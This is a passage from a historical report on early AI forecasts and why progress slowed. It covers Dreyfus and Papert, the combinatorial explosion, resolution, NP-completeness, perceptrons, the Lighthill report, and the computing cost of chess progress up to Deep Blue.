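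Dreyfus then asked which kind of difficulty the field had met. It might lie on a continuum, like velocity, where further gains become harder as one approaches the speed of light, or it might be a discontinuity, as with the man in the tree. In this report's terms, the first is a case of diminishing returns, although the comparison is not very hopeful, since nothing with mass can reach the speed of light.

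His answer was that the areas of intelligent activity are discontinuous and that the boundary was near. A slowdown alone could not establish this, because both possibilities would produce one. So Dreyfus also argued that people avoid the difficulties that programs run into, by handling information in three ways that programs lack:

- **Awareness at the edge of attention.** A chess player thinking aloud says he notices that a rook is undefended, and then works through the moves that might exploit it. Dreyfus asked how he came to notice the rook. He thought it impossible that the player had checked every piece in turn, since Newell, Shaw and Simon themselves estimated that people consider far fewer than a hundred positions before a move. Dreyfus concluded that the player first "zeroes in" on a promising part of the board and only then "counts out" the possibilities, which is all that a program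 does.
- **Telling the essential from the accidental.** Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote a program that planned its proofs by ignoring minor details. The logic puzzles it worked on allowed twelve operations, and the programmers had sorted these beforehand into eight essential ones and four inessential ones. Dreyfus thought that this sorting was the part that took insight.
- **Tolerance of ambiguity.** "Stand near me" means one thing to a child in a crowd and another to a fellow scientist at a bomb test. People make the meaning as exact as the situation requires and leave the rest vague, while a program needs exact data.

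He applied the same reasoning to the facts a program would need. Someone betting on a horse usually considers its age, its jockey and its past races. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just quarrelled with the owner, and the list of such possibilities is endless. A program can't finish examining every fact that might matter, but if it leaves some out, it will occasionally miss the one that decides the race. This argument resembles Bar-Hillel's objection to giving a translation program a universal encyclopedia.

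The horse-racing example is weak because people also miss such facts. To show that programs face a special barrier, Dreyfus needed a task that people do reliably and no program could do well enough, and translation was a better candidate than betting.

### The four areas of intelligent activity

Dreyfus explained the mixture of success and failure by dividing intelligent activity into four areas:

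| Area | What belongs to it | Could a digital computer do it? |
|---|---|---|
| I. Associationistic | Tasks where meaning and context do not matter, such as memorising nonsense syllables or looking up words one by one | Yes |
| II. Non-formal | Everyday tasks without exact rules, such as understanding a language, guessing riddles or recognising distorted patterns | No |
| III. Simple formal | Tasks with exact rules and manageable calculation, such as noughts and crosses, checkers or proofs in decidable logic | Yes |
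| IV. Complex formal | Tasks with exact rules but too many possibilities to calculate, such as chess, go or proofs in undecidable mathematics | Only to a small extent |

Dreyfus's best example from Area III was Wang's theorem prover, because it succeeded completely and without heuristics. He thought researchers had succeeded in Areas I and III and then generalised to the other two. Newell, Shaw and Simon had written that they built the Logic Theorist to learn how it is possible to prove theorems, discover scientific laws, play chess or understand English prose. Dreyfus noted that this list combines tasks from three of his areas. If he was right, success at proving theorems was very weak evidence that programs could come to understand English prose.

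This argument is more useful than the general warning about first steps because Dreyfus specified which successes are evidence for which later ones. But he drew two different kinds of distinction. Understanding a language differs from noughts and crosses because nobody has exact rules for it. Chess differs from checkers only in the number of possibilities. Dreyfus conceded that the distinction between simple and complex formal systems "need not be absolute", but argued that it becomes a difference in kind in practice because the possibilities multiply so fast. Faster computers and better ways of choosing moves could shift that boundary, so chess was a case of diminishing returns unless he could show that they would not help.

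Dreyfus used the comparison with alchemy to describe people who continue for too long after an early success. Alchemists had distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt. After several hundred years of failing to turn lead into gold, they still refused to believe that chemical methods could not do it. He added that people did eventually turn lead into gold, but only once they worked at the level of the atomic nucleus.

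Dreyfus did not claim that artificial intelligence was impossible. He expected machines for Area II to have to be quite unlike digital computers, and the brain was the only known example. He granted that a digital computer could in principle simulate the physics of a brain, but nobody knew the equations, and solving them would take far too long. In the meantime, he recommended combining people with computers. He thought a chess player would be "a formidable opponent" if he found the interesting part of the board himself and left the counting to a machine.

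### The case for going on

Before Dreyfus attacked the continuum view, Paul Armer had suggested in an article that one could place people and machines on a continuum of intelligence. Feigenbaum and Feldman opened their anthology with the same idea. They admitted that existing programs were still at the low end, but saw no reason why research should never reach human intelligence. In a passage Dreyfus quotes, they wrote that no evidence, argument or theorem had ever shown "an insurmountable hurdle along the continuum".

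The absence of a known barrier is a sound reason to continue the research, since nobody can find out how far a method goes without trying it, and one does not need proof of success before starting. It is a much weaker reason to expect success, because it is compatible with almost any outcome. Dreyfus rewrote the passage as a fifteenth-century alchemist might have put it, replacing human intelligence with the philosopher's stone, and every sentence still made sense. Nobody in the fifteenth century had proved that the stone was impossible either.

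Armer's own version was more careful. He wrote that a boundary might exist, but that there was no evidence it was close to the machines of his day. This makes the dispute about how far away the boundary is, which research can address. He also asked for milestones, clearly defined tasks that only people could do at the time but that machines might eventually accomplish. Listing these in advance would have let both sides see whether machines were moving along the continuum.

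Neither defence supports a date. "No known barrier" is not enough to justify Simon's forecast of twenty years, or Minsky's 1967 announcement that the problem would be substantially solved within a generation. Those forecasts also require knowing how long the continuum is and how fast research moves along it.

### Papert's reply

The most detailed answer to Dreyfus came from the mathematician Seymour Papert, who worked with Minsky at MIT. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, a draft memo with the subtitle "A Budget of Fallacies", is often abusive, but it separates three claims that Dreyfus had run together:

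1. There is a limit somewhere to what computers can do.
2. Artificial intelligence is stagnating.
3. The limit is not far beyond what programs have already done.

Papert agreed that computers have limits and gave Turing's result on the decision problem as an example. But people cannot provide a general decision procedure either, and knowing that a limit exists does not help a researcher who does not know where it is. The important claim was the third, which Papert thought rested on the second.

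Papert denied Dreyfus's claim that progress had stagnated. Dreyfus had drawn most of his examples from the 1963 anthology, which collected the earliest programs, and this alone might explain why early success seemed to lead to nothing. Papert listed newer work that Dreyfus had not mentioned. Daniel Bobrow's program solved algebra problems stated in English, Thomas Evans's solved geometric puzzles of the form "A is to B as C is to what?", and Adolfo Guzman's divided a line drawing into separate solid objects.

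Papert also objected to judging research only by how well finished programs perform. The pioneers of aviation built and flew whole aeroplanes, but later contributions came from metallurgists and mathematicians who could not have built one. He thought artificial intelligence had reached the stage of working on specific technical problems, which an outsider would mistake for stagnation. He may well have been right, but the continuum view is harder to test if a lack of visible results can be a sign of maturity, and its defenders need to say what would count as failure.

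Against the idea that people handle information in ways that no program can, Papert replied that Dreyfus kept mistaking his own inability to think of a procedure for proof that none existed. Dreyfus had argued, for example, that each word in a sentence depends on the others for its meaning, so that a program would have to settle all of them before it could settle any. Papert compared this with a pair of equations:

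x + y = 101

x − y = 99

Each unknown depends on the other, yet anyone can solve the equations together to get x = 100 and y = 1. Guzman's program used a similar approach to interpret drawings. A junction where one line runs into another is ambiguous on its own, so the program combined many such clues to decide which surfaces belonged to which object. Dreyfus had also claimed that a machine could not see the outline of a transparent cube first as facing one way and then the other. Papert said that a trivial use of Guzman's program would do it.

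The equations show that mutual dependence is not an obstacle in itself, but they leave open whether anyone could write such equations for a sentence. Papert accepted that resolving ambiguity was a serious practical problem for speech, vision and language, and denied only that Dreyfus had explained why.

His most general complaint was that Dreyfus ignored quantities. Dreyfus had written that a checkers program can explore all possibilities to a depth of as many as twenty moves, while chess has too many. Papert took the average number of legal moves as about 7 in checkers and 30 in chess. The number of sequences is then:

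| Moves ahead | Checkers | Chess |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7⁶, or about 118,000 | 30⁶, or 729 million |
| 20 | 7²⁰, or about 8 × 10¹⁶ | 30²⁰, or about 3.5 × 10²⁹ |

A machine that examined a million sequences a second would need about 2,500 years to look twenty moves ahead in checkers, so an exhaustive search to that depth was impractical in both checkers and chess. If Dreyfus meant only that a checkers program could occasionally follow a long forced sequence that far, a chess program could do the same. Chess is a much larger game than checkers, but Papert concluded that Dreyfus had presented a difference of degree as a difference of kind.

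Papert described four sorts of barrier that could slow progress even without a discontinuity. Turing barriers are absolute limits on what any finite machine can do. Theory barriers are gaps in researchers' knowledge. Economic barriers keep researchers from carrying out ideas that might need a hundred years of one person's programming or a memory of a billion bits. People barriers are shortages of talented researchers. Versatile print readers, for instance, had faced an economic barrier because they had to read more cheaply than human typists, but by 1968 customers could buy several dozen kinds. Dreyfus had compared AI researchers with the moon project, whose research budget Papert put at ten thousand times theirs.

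Papert believed that intelligence comes from a great deal of knowledge and the operations that use it, so a truly intelligent system would have to be large. He thought it almost perverse to draw conclusions from the failures of very small experiments. By the same reasoning, a program written by one or two people is too small for its success to be evidence of progress towards general intelligence. On this point, Papert's defence of the research supports Simon's forecasts no more than Dreyfus's attack did.

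Papert's case was stronger when he corrected some of Dreyfus's facts. Right after his claim about chess machines, Norbert Wiener had added that when they go wrong they "go very wrong and commit absurdities". Simon's "program" for finding winning combinations in chess was a set of rules for human players, and he had said in four places that it was restricted to moves that give check. Pappus's short proof about the isosceles triangle had reappeared in 1956, before anyone had written the geometry program, when researchers worked by hand through a set of rules Minsky had proposed. People then embellished the story as they retold it.

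### Dreyfus plays a computer

Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that no chess program could play even amateur chess. In 1967, Papert arranged for him to play against a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and Dreyfus lost badly. The artificial intelligence newsletter SIGART printed the game with his 1965 remark as the only comment. Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of 1965, not making a prediction.

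Dreyfus's protest was reasonable as a defense of that one sentence. But he had also written that the boundary of what computers could do was near, and had listed chess among the tasks they could manage only to a small extent. Papert gave him two choices. He could dismiss Greenblatt's program because it was not a world champion, but then a "near" boundary might still be beyond the ability of most people. Or he could admit that he had been wrong about chess, but then his way of locating the boundary was unreliable.

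Dreyfus was one amateur playing one game, so his loss is better evidence about his estimate than about the program's strength. The game is relevant because the program worked much as Bernstein's had ten years before. It ran on a digital computer, looked ahead through possible moves, and used heuristics to discard implausible ones. According to Papert, its advantages included better programming tools, thorough debugging, and a design that its programmers could easily understand and change. So more work on the same approach was still producing better play in chess, as one would expect from diminishing returns. The game had no bearing on Area II, where Dreyfus's case was stronger.

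### What an easy success is worth

A small calculation shows how little the early successes could do to settle the dispute. The probabilities are invented, as an illustration. Suppose someone begins by thinking the continuum view and the discontinuity view equally likely. On the continuum view, an easy problem will fall with a probability of 0.95. On the discontinuity view it is on the near side of the gap, so it will still fall with a probability of 0.90. If researchers then solve it, the probability of the continuum view becomes

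0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90) = 0.514

or about 51 per cent. The success was real, but both views predicted it almost equally, so it hardly changes the odds.

Ten such successes would raise the figure to about 63 per cent if they were independent. The early successes in theorem proving, problem solving and games were not fully independent, because Newell, Shaw and Simon worked in all three fields with related methods. The true figure would therefore be lower.

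Harder problems are more informative. In the next table each row starts again from even odds, with further invented probabilities:

| Problem | Chance of solving it, continuum view | Chance of solving it, discontinuity view | Continuum view after success | Continuum view after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.95 | 0.90 | 51% | 33% |
| Medium | 0.70 | 0.30 | 70% | 30% |
| Hard | 0.40 | 0.02 | 95% | 38% |

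Solving the hard problem would almost settle the question. Failing to solve it within a few years is weaker evidence, because on either view most attempts at hard problems fail at first. Failure is the strongest evidence when the problem is only moderately harder than those researchers have already solved.

The best test would therefore be a graded series of problems, fixed in advance. For translation, it might begin with sentences that a dictionary and a grammar can settle, continue with sentences that require one fact about the world, such as the size of a toy box, and end with those that require several. Researchers would record the work and computing each grade took. If every grade takes ten times the effort of the one before, returns are diminishing, but researchers can still estimate the effort the next grade will take. If results stop improving at some grade regardless of effort, that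 is evidence of a discontinuity. Fixing the series in advance matters because the designers of the 1954 demonstration chose sentences to suit their program.

Nobody had run such a test by 1965, so Dreyfus had to rely on stagnation. A few years of stagnation are stronger evidence when people have been trying hard to make progress. In machine translation, hundreds of people had worked for years on one well-defined goal, with plenty of money, and kept meeting the same difficulty with meaning. That was substantial evidence against their methods. In chess, a handful of programmers had produced programs that played only a few games, at least one of them with known errors. Their lack of progress was weak evidence, as Greenblatt's chess program soon showed.

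Dreyfus later adopted a stricter test from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos. A research programme is "degenerating" if it begins with impressive results in a limited domain, spreads to similar problems, and then meets important phenomena that consistently resist its techniques. Researchers abandon it once a better alternative appears. In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1992) applied this description to the attempt to produce general intelligence from facts and rules. By his count the attempt had lasted some fifty years, and neural networks were the alternative. He acknowledged that nobody had proved the attempt impossible.

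## Why the same methods failed on larger problems, 1965-1976

Dreyfus attributed the slowdown to abilities that people have and programs lack. Another explanation, which doesn't depend on whether he was right about people, is the combinatorial explosion. For any program that searches, the number of possibilities grows exponentially as the problem gets larger.

### The arithmetic of search

Suppose a program has 10 choices at every step. There are 100 paths of two steps, 100,000 of five steps and 10 billion of ten steps. In general, b choices at each step give bᵈ paths of d steps. If the program can search all the five-step paths in one second, searching the ten-step paths would take more than a day and the fifteen-step paths more than 300 years.

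A faster computer helps less than one might expect. A machine a thousand times as fast can search a thousand times as many paths, but that adds only three steps, because 10³ is 1,000. A heuristic that rules out half the choices at each step does more. It leaves 5¹⁰, or about 10 million, ten-step paths instead of 10 billion. The next table gives the greatest number of steps that a program can search completely:

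| Choices left at each step | With time for 10 billion paths | On a machine 1,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 steps | 13 steps |
| 5 | 14 steps | 18 steps |
| 2 | 33 steps | 43 steps |

Better heuristics multiply the depth a program can reach, while faster machines only add to it. In every row, though, each further step still takes a fixed multiple of the computation needed for the one before, so the returns on added computation diminish.

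Heuristics are also more likely to discard the correct solution as problems get longer. A heuristic that keeps the right choice 95 per cent of the time at each step would keep the whole solution in 77 per cent of five-step problems, but in only 36 per cent of twenty-step ones. Someone who tested it on short problems would therefore overestimate its reliability.

### Shannon's estimate for chess

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) calculated the combinatorial explosion in chess before the programs of the 1950s existed. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so a move by White and a reply by Black give roughly 1,000 possibilities, and 40 such pairs give roughly 10¹²⁰. Shannon wrote that a machine calculating one variation every microsecond would need over 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move, though his own figures give more than 10¹⁰⁶ years. A dictionary listing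 the right move for every possible position was just as impractical, because it would need about 10⁴³ entries.

Since perfect play was out of reach and merely legal play was trivial, Shannon aimed for something in between. His program would look a few moves ahead and score the resulting positions, counting 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, with adjustments for features like weak pawns.

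Shannon knew these numbers but still hoped that a solution for chess would "act as a wedge" in attacking more important problems. He listed machines that would translate languages, make strategic decisions in simplified military operations, orchestrate a melody and carry out logical deductions, and he believed all of them were "possible developments in the immediate future". This was much more hopeful than his 1956 warning about information theory.

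He chose chess partly because its rules clearly define the moves and the goal, and because its separate squares and pieces suit a digital computer. Translation has neither advantage, so a good chess program would be weak evidence that a good translation program was near.

### Resolution

The same growth affected programs that reason in logic. Wang's program had proved all the theorems he tried from *Principia*, but they belonged to an easy part of logic. In 1965 the logician John Alan Robinson published a method for proving theorems in the full logic that includes "all" and "some". Given suitable axioms, mathematicians can express all their reasoning in this logic, so a program that proved theorems in it well might reason about almost anything.

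Robinson, in *A Machine-Oriented Logic Based on the Resolution Principle*, used a single rule of inference. From "A or B" and "not A, or C", the program infers "B or C". To prove a statement, it adds the denial of that statement to the premises and looks for a contradiction. Take these three lines, where the first holds for every x:

1. x is not copper, or x conducts electricity.
2. This wire is copper.
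3. This wire does not conduct electricity.

Line 3 denies what the program has to prove. If x is this wire, the second half of line 1 contradicts line 3, so the two cancel and leave "This wire is not copper". That cancels with line 2 and leaves nothing, which means the three lines contradict each other. The denial must therefore be false, so the wire conducts electricity.

The program has to determine that x should be this wire. Earlier provers substituted one object after another and tested the results, which produced enormous lists. Robinson's method compares the two expressions and computes the most general substitution that makes them match.

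He also reported a small example of how much the choice of method could matter. A program by Paul Gilmore had found no proof after 21 minutes on an IBM 704, but a person could solve the problem by hand in 30 minutes using a better procedure, by Martin Davis and Hilary Putnam.

Robinson proved that his rule is complete, which means that if a set of statements is contradictory, a program that keeps applying the rule will eventually find the contradiction. But he warned that it would be "very inefficient" to apply the rule in the simplest way, which is to combine every pair of statements that can be combined, add the results to the list, and repeat.

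Suppose, for illustration, that the program starts with 20 lines and one pair in ten produces a new line. After one round it has 39 lines, after two 94, after three 457, after four about 10,400 and after five more than five million. Almost none of them will be relevant to the question. Some sets of lines never stop producing more. For example, the program infers from "0 is a number" and "if x is a number, so is the next one" that 1 is a number, that 2 is a number, and so on forever. Robinson found a test that stops the program in this case, but Church's theorem implies that no correct procedure can stop in every case.

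The flood of useless consequences soon appeared in practice. Davis (2001), in *The Early History of Automated Deduction*, writes that plain resolution could "easily produce many thousands of clauses without reaching a proof" ("clauses" are Robinson's lines). Researchers therefore looked for rules about which lines to combine first. Under one such rule, the "set of support" strategy of 1965, the program never combines two of the original premises with each other, so every new line has some connection with the denied conclusion.

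Such rules could be enough for a mathematical problem with half a dozen axioms. But some researchers also wanted to use resolution for everyday knowledge. *The Application of Theorem Proving to Question-Answering Systems* (Green, 1969) described a system that took facts and questions in logical form and used a resolution prover to find the answers. This was close to the machine Weaver had imagined in 1949, which would deduce whatever followed from its premises.

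A system of this kind needs a large stock of facts, and each new fact gives the prover more statements to combine. Adding facts can therefore slow it down, even on questions it could already answer, whereas people usually answer questions about a subject faster as they learn more about it.

### Problems that may have no fast method

For many common problems, computer scientists in the early 1970s found a reason to doubt that any method could avoid the search.

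Computer scientists call a method fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² or n³. For a problem of size 50, a method that takes n² steps needs 2,500, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs more than a quadrillion.

For many problems it is easy to check an answer but apparently hard to find one. For example, do any of the numbers 13, 24, 29, 37, 41 and 58 add up to exactly 100? Checking the answer 13 + 29 + 58 takes one sum. To find it, one might have to try all 64 possible selections, and with 40 numbers there are more than a trillion.

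Telling whether a formula in propositional logic is always true is a problem of the same kind. A row of the truth table that makes the formula false is quick to check but may be hard to find. In 1971, Cook proved in *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures* that this problem is in a sense the hardest of its type, because anyone with a fast way to solve it could use it to quickly solve every problem whose answers are quick to check.

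In 1972 Richard Karp showed that 21 problems are equally hard in this sense, including the one about sums, scheduling jobs with deadlines, and colouring a network so that no two neighbours match. Computer scientists call such problems NP-complete. One can translate any problem with quickly checkable answers into any of them, so a fast method for one would give a fast method for all. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

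The Dartmouth proposal called for a theory of how much calculation a task requires, and Cook and Karp later supplied an important part of one. Davis had run into the problem of excessive calculation before that theory existed. His 1954 program proved that the sum of two even numbers is even, which he called its "great triumph". It used a procedure that can prove or disprove any statement about the addition of whole numbers, but the procedure's worst-case running time grows faster than exponentially.

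It is tempting to conclude that machines cannot be intelligent because intelligence involves NP-complete problems. This does not follow, for several reasons:

- If no fast method exists, every method will be slow on some cases, but the cases that people care about may be easy, as the theorems of *Principia* were for Wang's program. Modern programs settle many very large formulas from industry.
- People do not solve the worst cases either. Nobody can look at a difficult formula with 300 letters and say whether it is always true, so a machine does not need that ability to match human intelligence.
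- A good answer is often enough. A delivery driver wants a short route and rarely needs the shortest one.
- The theory describes how the work grows with the size of the problem. It has no direct consequences for chess on the ordinary board, which has only one size.

A program can solve any NP-complete problem by trying every possible answer, but the computation required may grow so fast that this is impractical for large problems. Cook and Karp therefore described what may be very steep diminishing returns, rather than a discontinuity like the one Turing found when he proved that no general procedure exists for Hilbert's decision problem.

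### What a single-layer perceptron cannot learn

Some researchers had hoped to avoid both search and handwritten rules by building machines that learn. In the late 1950s, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, a device that learns to sort patterns into two classes. In its simplest form, it multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and fires if the total is above a threshold. After each mistake, the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly. If any set of weights sorts the training patterns correctly, this procedure will find one.

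In their book *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Papert asked which jobs have such weights. Exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on, does not. Call the weights a and b and the threshold t:

| Inputs that are on | Should it fire? | What this requires |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | No | 0 ≤ t |
| The first | Yes | a > t |
| The second | Yes | b > t |
| Both | No | a + b ≤ t |

The two middle rows give a + b > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so a + b > t. This contradicts the last row, so no suitable weights exist for training to find.

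An extra unit that is on only when both inputs are on solves the problem. If each input has a weight of 1 and this unit has a weight of −2, the total is 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise. But the number of units and the size of the weights grow quickly in larger versions of the task, where the perceptron has to tell whether an odd number of inputs is on. With three inputs, the same formula needs a unit for each input, each pair and the whole group, with weights of 1, −2 and 4 respectively. With ten inputs, it needs 1,023 units and weights of up to 512 in magnitude.

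Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can tell whether the number of active inputs is odd or even only if at least one of its units looks at all the inputs. They also proved that, for deciding whether a drawing is all in one piece, the number of points some unit must examine grows without limit as drawings get larger. A perceptron whose units each examined only a few points could therefore succeed on small pictures and fail on larger ones.

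This discontinuity was proven, but only for one kind of device. A second layer of neurons makes exclusive-or easy. One neuron fires for "A or B", another for "A and B", and a third fires if the first is on and the second is off. McCulloch and Pitts had shown in 1943 that such nets exist. These nets were hard to train, because when a net with several layers makes a mistake, it is not obvious which weights caused it.

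Minsky and Papert had no comparable theorem for these deeper nets. They expected the extension to many layers to be "sterile", but called this an intuitive judgement and invited others to confirm or reject it. A practical way to train such nets became widely known in the 1980s.

### Lighthill's report

By 1972, Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more requests to fund artificial intelligence. It asked James Lighthill, a professor of applied mathematics at Cambridge, for an outsider's opinion. He spent two months reading and corresponding with researchers. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains his survey and comments by four other scientists.

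Lighthill divided the field into three categories:

| Category | Aim | Lighthill's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A: Advanced Automation | To replace people in particular tasks, such as reading print, translating or proving theorems | Some respectable achievements, but far fewer than people had hoped for |
| B: Bridge activity, or Building Robots | To imitate human abilities such as using language or co-ordinating hand and eye, usually in a game or on a table top | Slow and discouraging; did not connect the other two |
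| C: Computer-based study of the central nervous system | To test theories about the brain and the mind | Respectable; had helped psychologists reject theories that could not work |

He supported work in categories A and C. Category B mattered most for general intelligence, and he wrote that a general-purpose program "seems as remote as ever".

People had entered the field around 1950, and even around 1960, with high expectations, but Lighthill found that discoveries in no part of it had "produced the major impact that was then promised". In 1972, respected scientists were still telling him that an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge was possible in the 1980s. He thought that anyone judging such predictions should look at how the earlier ones had turned out.

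James Lighthill singled out one general cause of the disappointments in AI research, a "failure to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion". In theorem proving, he reported, the explosion quickly cancelled the benefit of faster computers. Programs could learn to recognise words from more and more speakers only if the vocabulary was tiny, such as the ten digits.

The hardest case for Lighthill was a program by Terry Winograd of MIT, which held typed conversations in English about coloured blocks on an imaginary table and carried out orders to stack them. Lighthill admired it and admitted that it had revived some researchers' optimism. But he pointed out that a large computer and very sophisticated programming were barely enough for a slow conversation about a few blocks. He expected the combinatorial explosion to stop the methods from extending to a much wider subject.

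Lighthill's best evidence was that programs succeeded when their designers supplied a great deal of human knowledge about one subject. His example was DENDRAL, which used detailed knowledge of chemistry to work out the structure of molecules from the masses of their fragments. Chess programs played as well as experienced amateurs in English county clubs, but they scored positions with a formula that people had supplied. Knowledge of molecules doesn't help a program play chess. If every subject needs its own stock of knowledge, success in one is little evidence of success in the next, even if no subject has a barrier to progress.

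Lighthill's argument from the combinatorial explosion is less conclusive. More facts give a program more combinations to consider, but some facts let it ignore most of them. A program that knows the size of a toy box can reject one meaning of "pen" without exploring it. DENDRAL, Lighthill's own example, succeeded this way, which shows that knowledge can reduce the explosion as well as cause it. He also had no way to tell how far the methods would go. He judged recognizing handwritten characters "completely out of reach", but by the 1990s machines were reading handwritten postcodes and cheques.

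### McCarthy's reply and the television debate

Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, replied in the same volume that B should stand for basic research. He found it hard to see how A and C could flourish without it.

McCarthy made a similar objection in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* (1974). He thought Lighthill's categories left out the field's main scientific work, which was to study how to represent information and solve problems, whether in a person, an animal or a machine. Chess, for example, seems to require looking ahead "whether the apparatus is made of neurons or transistors". On this view, a chess program can teach researchers something even if it has no practical use and doesn't resemble a brain.

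McCarthy also corrected Lighthill on chess. Experiments had shown that choosing which moves to examine mattered even more than the formula for scoring positions. When a program made a mistake, it had usually failed to examine the right line of play. McCarthy had bet £250 that programs would play better than an experienced amateur by 1978, though he would not be "extremely surprised" to lose. He expected that to reach master level, programs would have to search better and also recognise the patterns that chess players call ideas.

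Lighthill had compared artificial intelligence unfavourably with conventional engineering, which had produced an automatic landing system for aircraft with a failure rate below one in ten million. McCarthy answered that radio signals guide the system to a straight runway that is guaranteed to be clear, and that landing on an unmarked dirt strip that might have cows or potholes would require artificial intelligence. His example shows why an engineer can solve a restricted version of a problem long before the general one.

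McCarthy replied that people in the field had recognised the combinatorial explosion "from the beginning", and that a heuristic is usually defined as a device for reducing it. Shannon's 1950 paper supports him. But researchers could know about the explosion and still misjudge how much heuristics could reduce it. McCarthy conceded that some people had been "briefly over-optimistic" about general-purpose heuristics for theorem proving.

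McCarthy also explained why the forecasts had failed. In his account, someone occasionally invents a general scheme that is supposed to handle any problem once it has the necessary knowledge. The inventors of GPS, and later of the programming language PLANNER, published predictions that assumed their schemes would work. McCarthy wrote that the predictions might have come true if the schemes had been adequate. He still thought that one such scheme would probably work eventually, and called the field's progress so far "only moderately successful".

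The BBC televised a debate from the Royal Institution in London in June 1973. Lighthill repeated his conclusion about category B, that the general-purpose robot was a mirage. McCarthy, the psychologist Richard Gregory and Donald Michie opposed him. Michie's group at Edinburgh had built a robot that could assemble simple toys from a heap of parts. His side could present it as a step towards more general machines, but Lighthill did not consider success with a few known objects to be evidence of generality.

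According to an archivist's overview of Lighthill and colleagues, British academics and the research council had a "massive loss of confidence" in artificial intelligence that lasted almost a decade.

### A steep slope or a barrier

Diminishing returns would explain why these methods failed on larger problems. If each added step multiplies the work by ten, a program that does well on five-step problems will fail on fifteen-step ones, even if the problems differ only in length. The hope that the programs of the 1950s only needed faster computers was therefore mistaken wherever the number of possibilities grew this way.

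The failures on larger problems do not prove that the methods had reached a discontinuity. Chess programs could beat a beginner in 1956 and played as well as a good club player by 1972, mostly through better versions of the same approach. Machine translation had not improved comparably, so a discontinuity was a more plausible explanation there. To settle the question, researchers had to test the methods with far more computing power, or find a better way to use it.

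## What became of the forecasts for theorem proving and chess, 1976-2026

In November 1957, Simon made four forecasts for the next ten years. None had clearly come true by 1967. The table lists the best candidate for fulfilling each one.

| Forecast | Due | Best candidate | Delay | What people dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A computer is world chess champion | 1967 | Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov, 1997 | 30 years | The match was not for the official title |
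| A computer discovers and proves an important new theorem | 1967 | The AI proofs of 2026, above all of the Riemann hypothesis | 59 years | How much people contributed, and whether a less important theorem of 1996 already qualifies |
| A computer writes music that critics value | 1967 | David Cope's programs of the 1980s and 1990s | Roughly 20 to 30 years | Whether imitating dead composers counts |
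| Most psychological theories take the form of programs | 1967 | None | Not fulfilled | How loosely to read the forecast, which also allowed qualitative statements |

Cope, an American composer, wrote software that recombined patterns from a composer's works into new pieces in the same style. Some listeners mistook its imitations of Bach for real Bach, while some critics found them empty. Simon had not specified which critics had to approve, so no single event could settle whether his forecast about music had come true. Psychologists have built many computer models of memory and problem solving, but most of their theories are still verbal or statistical.

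### Deep Blue

McCarthy lost the £250 he had bet on chess programs against the chess master David Levy, who won a match against the program Chess 4.7 in 1978. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) quotes a remark that Levy had seen no point in a formal challenge before 1977 because no program was good enough.

Nineteen years later, in May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3½ points to 2½ over six games. (Thompson and colleagues date the victory to 1996, when Deep Blue won one game against him but lost the match.) The machine had 480 processors built for chess and examined 200 million positions a second. It still looked ahead and scored positions with a formula written by people, as Shannon had proposed in 1950, but it was about 200 times as fast as the machine he had imagined.

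In *Re: Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, a mailing-list post, Crocker (1997) denied that Deep Blue's win over Kasparov fulfilled the forecast. He argued that IBM had built Deep Blue specifically to beat Kasparov, and that it would probably not have got through the preliminary rounds of a world championship. The official title is a poor test, however, because Simon had made an exception in case the rules barred computers from competing. A better test is whether a computer could beat the strongest human player, and later programs clearly could. In 2021 the best program, Stockfish 13, had a rating of 3547, 665 points above the highest that any person has reached. Under the usual formula, a player that far behind would score about two points in a hundred games, although ratings earned mostly against computers are only roughly comparable with human ones.

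### What each gain cost

Thompson and colleagues measured how much computing this progress took. They collected records of chess programs from Bernstein's in 1957 to Komodo 13.1 in 2019, using games against people up to 2006 and games between computers after that. They then compared each program's Elo rating, the standard measure of strength in chess, with the computing power it used. They did the same for Go and for three practical fields:

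| Field | Change that goes with ten times the computing | Share of the variation that computing explains |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Temperature forecasts three days ahead | Error smaller by a third of a degree Fahrenheit | 73-94% |
| Predicting how proteins fold | 6.7 points on a scale of 0 to 100 | 87% |
| BP's exploratory drilling for oil at sea | Success rate higher by 43 percentage points | 85% |

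A chess player rated 242 points above an opponent should score about 80 per cent against them. If a program gains 242 points from ten times the computing, it needs a hundred times the computing to gain 484, so the returns diminish. Gaining 1,000 points would take roughly 14,000 times the computing, and gaining 2,000 would take more than 180 million times. Ratings still rose steadily, by an average of 37.6 points a year, because the computing that chess programs used grew by 38 per cent a year. At 242 points per tenfold increase, that growth would account for about 34 of the 37.6 points.

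The calculation probably gives computing too much credit. Programmers were improving their methods in the same years, and comparing ratings with computing cannot fully separate the two effects. Thompson and colleagues themselves cite a study which found that a modern chess program would have reached Kasparov's level on an ordinary personal computer from 1994, whereas Deep Blue needed far more hardware three years later. Some of the other figures are based on little data. The protein figure comes from five systems, because almost none of the roughly 200 papers they reviewed reported the amount of computing used, and the oil figure comes from a single company.

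The oil figures do measure how much harder the remaining problems became. With a fixed amount of computing, BP's success rate would have fallen by an estimated 14 percentage points a year because the easier wells were running out. More computing offset this growing difficulty.

### Go and learned evaluation

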